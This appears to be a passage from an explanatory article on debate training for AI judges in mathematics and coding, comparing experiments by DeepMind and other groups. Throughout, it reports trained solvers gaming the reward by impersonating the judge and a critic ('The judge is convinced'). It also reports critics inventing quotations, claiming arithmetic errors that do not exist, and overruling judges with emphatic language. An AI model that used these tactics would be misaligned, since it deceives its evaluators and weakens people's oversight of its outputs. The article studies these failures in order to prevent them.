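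To follow the judge's quality during training, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. Suppose the judge accepts a share $a$ of the correct solutions and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. If $p$ is the share of all solutions that are correct and $q$ is the share that the judge accepts, then

$$\text{MCC}=(a-b)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}.$$

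A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge who guesses scores about 0. The invented figures below show why this score is more informative than judge accuracy. In both columns, 70 of the solver's 100 solutions are correct.

| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 65 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Solver's average reward | 0.75 | 0.94 |
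| Judge accuracy | 85% | 74% |
| MCC | 0.63 | 0.29 |

The solver has learned no mathematics, but its reward has risen by a quarter. The judge's accuracy of 74% is only four percentage points higher than it would be if the judge accepted every solution. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) shows that the verdicts are now much less correlated with whether the solutions are correct. The DeepMind team defined reward hacking as a fall in the MCC during training. The MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

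### The moves that training produced

One competition problem shows how the solver won without a critic. During the day, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary types from the top of the pile whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch.

The solver assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. Each of the first seven letters is then either on the pile or not, which gives $2^7=128$ orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may type some older letters before it arrives. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of $k+1$ places in the order or be missing from it, so the correct total is

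$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704.$$

After giving its reasoning, the solver added comments written as if by the judge and a critic who wasn't there, both approving every step. It repeated that the argument was clear and correct, and called it an "Easy win". The judge restated the solver's reasoning and accepted its answer of 128.

By 30% of the way through training, this impersonation appeared about 90% of the time, and by 60% it appeared almost always. As it spread, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the solver didn't learn this tactic, but both debaters learned others. In some runs, the team also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its evaluation to fewer than 50 words.

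| Set-up | Solver's moves | Critic's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Normal judge, no critic | Impersonating the judge or a critic, authoritative language, unjustified shortcuts, calling the problem flawed | – |
| Normal judge, with a critic | Shortcuts, occasionally calling the problem flawed | Pointing out real gaps, nitpicking the wording; bold type and emphatic language at 150 words |
| Weakened judge, no critic | Impersonation, including statements such as "The judge is convinced" | – |
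| Weakened judge, with a critic | Much the same as with the normal judge | Inventing quotations, falsely claiming that the solver misread the problem, bold type and capitals |
| Weakened judge, critic and rebuttal | Bold type, capitals and accusations in the rebuttal | Similar bluffs |

The nitpicking was often about whether a number should be real or complex. It sometimes won a few of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority. The invented quotations worked better. They easily swayed the weakened judge, even though it could have checked their wording against the problem and solution it was given.

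People would probably not be fooled by a solution that tells them what they already think of it. Invented quotations, confident language and long lists of small objections are more worrying because they could work on a hurried human reader. Verifying quotations would stop the invented ones. We can't tell from this how often any of these moves would succeed with people, but researchers could find out by showing the transcripts to human judges.

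Some debates worked as intended. In one problem, the solver had to minimise an expression and gave a value of about 15.86, when the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic explained in a few sentences that no real numbers could produce the solver's value, and the judge checked the objection and rejected the solution. On another problem, the solver was right, but the critic complained that the solver's check of a special case was contradictory. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the complaint.

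### Rewards that overrode instructions

The critic's instructions had little effect on its final behaviour. One version told it to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and attacks only errors that change the answer. Another told it to find the strongest case against every solution. Under both versions, critics conceded often at first but rarely later, and ended up nitpicking. The judge's instructions told it to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic would look for faults even in correct solutions, but emphatic critics could still occasionally dominate.

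The same pressure could also push towards correct answers. In another set of runs, the team instructed the solver to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. At first it did so, sometimes revealing this by remarking that it was supposed to be wrong. Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, probably because a correct solution was the easier way to win. Its peak accuracy was about the same as that of a solver with normal instructions.

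Critics instructed to mislead the weakened judge, however, kept claiming nonexistent arithmetic errors, and the judge kept accepting these claims. The solver still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

The team also trained the critic on a fixed set of solutions, using the true answers. The critic learned to label the solutions fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The team suggests that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge too rarely changed its verdict in response to the critic's arguments. Either problem would make it harder for an honest debater to convince the judge, even when the debater knows the right answer.

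When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the ability to win the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than the ability to find right answers. This may be because a judge's weakness is much the same from one problem to the next, while a method for counting letters on a pile helps with few other problems. If so, developers could train on mostly sound questions and still get a model that uses tricks to win approval everywhere.

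### A limit on length

The critic in the main experiment had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward in proportion to any excess. The team introduced the limit because, in preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The solver's accuracy also collapsed in those runs, according to the post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

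The collapse may have happened because a critic that always wins leaves the solver nothing to learn from. If the judge rejects every solution, $r$ is 0 for right and wrong answers alike. The team also blames the order of the debate. The critic sees the solution before choosing an objection, so the solver has to write something that will survive any objection.

Although the paper's main result favours debate, the team concludes that training with debate probably leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players. Adding an opponent didn't protect this judge until the team noticed how the opponent was winning and changed the rules to prevent it. The team could notice this because it had the true answers. On questions without known answers, developers who saw a critic winning often would have to work out whether the solutions were bad or the judge was easily misled.

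All three word limits, the longest of which was 150 words, prevented the collapse, and accuracy was similar with each. However, a critic may need more space to explain a subtle error to a judge who is worse at mathematics. In 150 words, a critic can point out that the letter puzzle has missing cases, but may not have room to explain an error spread over many steps. The team regards this as one of the main problems to solve, either with better rules or with judges strong enough to read long critiques safely.

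Khan and colleagues capped speeches at 150 words in the story debates for the same reason. Debates with human judges may also need a cap, since verbosity seemed to help debaters in the detective debates too, but nobody knows what the limit should be.

Besides trying to control length, the team tested two other methods without a critic. In some runs, it showed the judge two solutions at once and asked which was better. In others, it had the solver write in short numbered steps. Both methods did worse than ordinary RLAIF. With pairs of solutions, the judge often preferred one for reasons other than correctness, and the solver learned to exploit this faster.

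In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal from the solver added nothing. It did help with the weakened judge, where judge quality and accuracy held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. The rebuttal brought accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone. The solver used its extra turn to shout and make accusations, so the benefit didn't come from a more civil or careful debate.

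### Better answers and worse verdicts

Another team, which trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time, reported that the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge, so the verdicts got worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the difference between the two teams' results partly to how capable the models were before training.

| | DeepMind's experiment | The other team's experiment |
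|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Problems | Harder competition problems | An older, easier set |
| Skill before training | Slightly below 66%, with much left to learn | Near the ceiling, until the team limited the model to 768 tokens |
| Solver's accuracy | Rose and stayed near its peak | Rose |
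| Judge quality | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Fell |

Starting skill matters because a critic that already recognises almost every wrong solution has little mathematics left to learn, but can still learn to be more persuasive. In DeepMind's experiment, there was still mathematics to learn in both roles, so training could reward the critic for finding errors it had previously missed.

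The other team's critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms. When it had two turns, it first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then declared it wrong in the last speech of the debate, when the solver could no longer reply. With the weaker judge, the share of right verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge declined in the same way, but more slowly. These results come from a single random seed, so the exact timing means little.

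It may seem odd that the solver improved while the judge got worse. In this kind of training, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and what counts is how each attempt's reward compares with the average:

$$\text{advantage}_i=r_i-\bar r.$$

Suppose the judge gives correct solutions an average score of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.5. A harsh critic then lowers these averages to 0.4 and 0.1. The judge now leans towards rejecting both kinds, but training still favours correct solutions because they score higher.

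A developer who only wants a better solver may tolerate many wrong verdicts as long as right answers keep scoring higher. The solver stops learning, however, when the critic becomes so effective that all solutions score the same. People who rely on the verdicts themselves can't accept that many errors, and anyone watching this critic's debates would have repeatedly heard confident attacks on correct answers.

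Starting skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two experiments. The other team's limit of 768 tokens, or nearly 600 words, gave the critic about four times as much space as DeepMind's longest limit. DeepMind's own critic also came to dominate when its length was unrestricted. The two experiments' results on critics are therefore quite consistent, and nobody has yet separated the effects of length, starting skill and having the last word.

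### When a critic makes rewards more reliable

A simpler test leaves the models untrained and measures whether a critic helps a judge assign the right rewards. Elasky and colleagues ran this test in May 2026 with five pairs of models on programming tasks and logic puzzles. In three of the five pairs, the critic recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims, which are the two conditions described earlier.

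For those three, the critic helped mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. They did so 7 to 10 percentage points less often than with a lone adviser, and rejected correct solutions about as often. This is more useful for training than a drop in wrongly rejected solutions, because accepting a bad solution reinforces bad reasoning, while rejecting a good one wastes an example.

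The other two judges' behavior was more worrying. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Stronger model and judge | Judge checked, with a lone adviser | Judge checked, in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
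| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

In the last two rows, the judges checked less when a critic was there to disagree. A critic rewarded for winning would easily persuade such a judge, because the judge would not test the claims the critic made up.

Being better at checking solutions than at producing them isn't enough to explain when critics help, because every stronger model had that ability, including in the two pairs that gained nothing. Extra computing power doesn't explain the benefit either, at least for programming, since a second independent adviser did not close the gap.

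Elasky and colleagues suggest that before relying on a critic and a judge, developers test whether the critic is the better classifier and whether the judge checks its claims. That seems sensible, but five critic-judge pairs are too few to establish a rule. A test done before training could also go out of date. In DeepMind's experiment, the model started at about the judge's level and later overtook it, so a critic that offered the judge little at first could become useful, but it could also become better at fooling the judge.

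### Choosing the best attempts instead of training

Training debaters is expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment instead generated many solutions and critiques and calculated what would happen if each side kept the ones that did best with the judge. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500. The judge, a weaker model, scored each debate from 0 to 1 for how likely the solution was to be correct.

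This is a form of best-of-N sampling, but the group could vary its strength without generating anything new. If $N$ solutions are in order from the worst score to the best, and a solver draws $n$ of them at random (possibly drawing the same one twice) and keeps the best, it ends up with the solution in position $i$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected when $n=1$ and about an 18% chance when $n=10$. The critic instead keeps the critique that lowers the score most.

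A stronger critic can change which solution wins. Suppose solution A scores 0.9 after one critique and 0.3 after another, while solution B scores 0.6 and 0.5. On average, A wins by 0.6 to 0.55. If the critic always finds its best attack, only the lower scores count, and B wins by 0.5 to 0.3. This change is an improvement if the attack on A exposes a real flaw, but a mistake if the attack is a bluff.

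Arcadia Alignment tried this on 28 questions across programming, visual grid puzzles and formal proofs. On programming questions without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score produced more convincing but less accurate answers. The same selection raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming questions and the proofs. Adding a rebuttal as well helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with proofs, where letting the solver think for longer worked better than debate.

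Making the critic stronger had almost no effect on average. One reason may be that its success depended on the question. On five of the ten programming questions, stronger critics were better at finding an input that made the program fail. On another, even the strongest critic couldn't find one, and selection seemed to make the result worse.

One of the successful critiques is less reassuring because its decisive counterexample contained a mistake. The task was to find how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point on a star-shaped network, starting from the centre. The solver had guessed a formula that fitted the one sample it had. The critic tried a star with two arms of one point each, where the formula gives 6, and said the right answer was 4. The judge's score for the program fell to 0. The right answer is 5, since the first step always reaches one end and getting from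 there to the other takes four steps on average. The judge was right to reject the program, but evidently didn't need to notice the critic's mistake to do so.

In a brief follow-up posted with the results, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little except on programming questions with a rebuttal. Much of the benefit of extra critiques may therefore come from reducing noise in the judge's scores rather than from competition between the debaters.

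By contrast, in DeepMind's preliminary runs, debate did no better than having no critic when the critic stayed fixed while the solver trained. DeepMind concluded that the critic and solver have to learn together. The results may be compatible, because a solver that trains for long enough can learn to beat a fixed critic, while choosing among 50 existing solutions gives it little chance to do so. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its selection may have been too weak to show the value of a stronger critic.

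Its method also treats every question separately, so it can't reveal a trick that works on all of them, such as impersonating the judge. Training strengthened that trick on one problem after another until it appeared in nearly all of DeepMind's solutions, but a sample of the untrained model's solutions might not have contained it.
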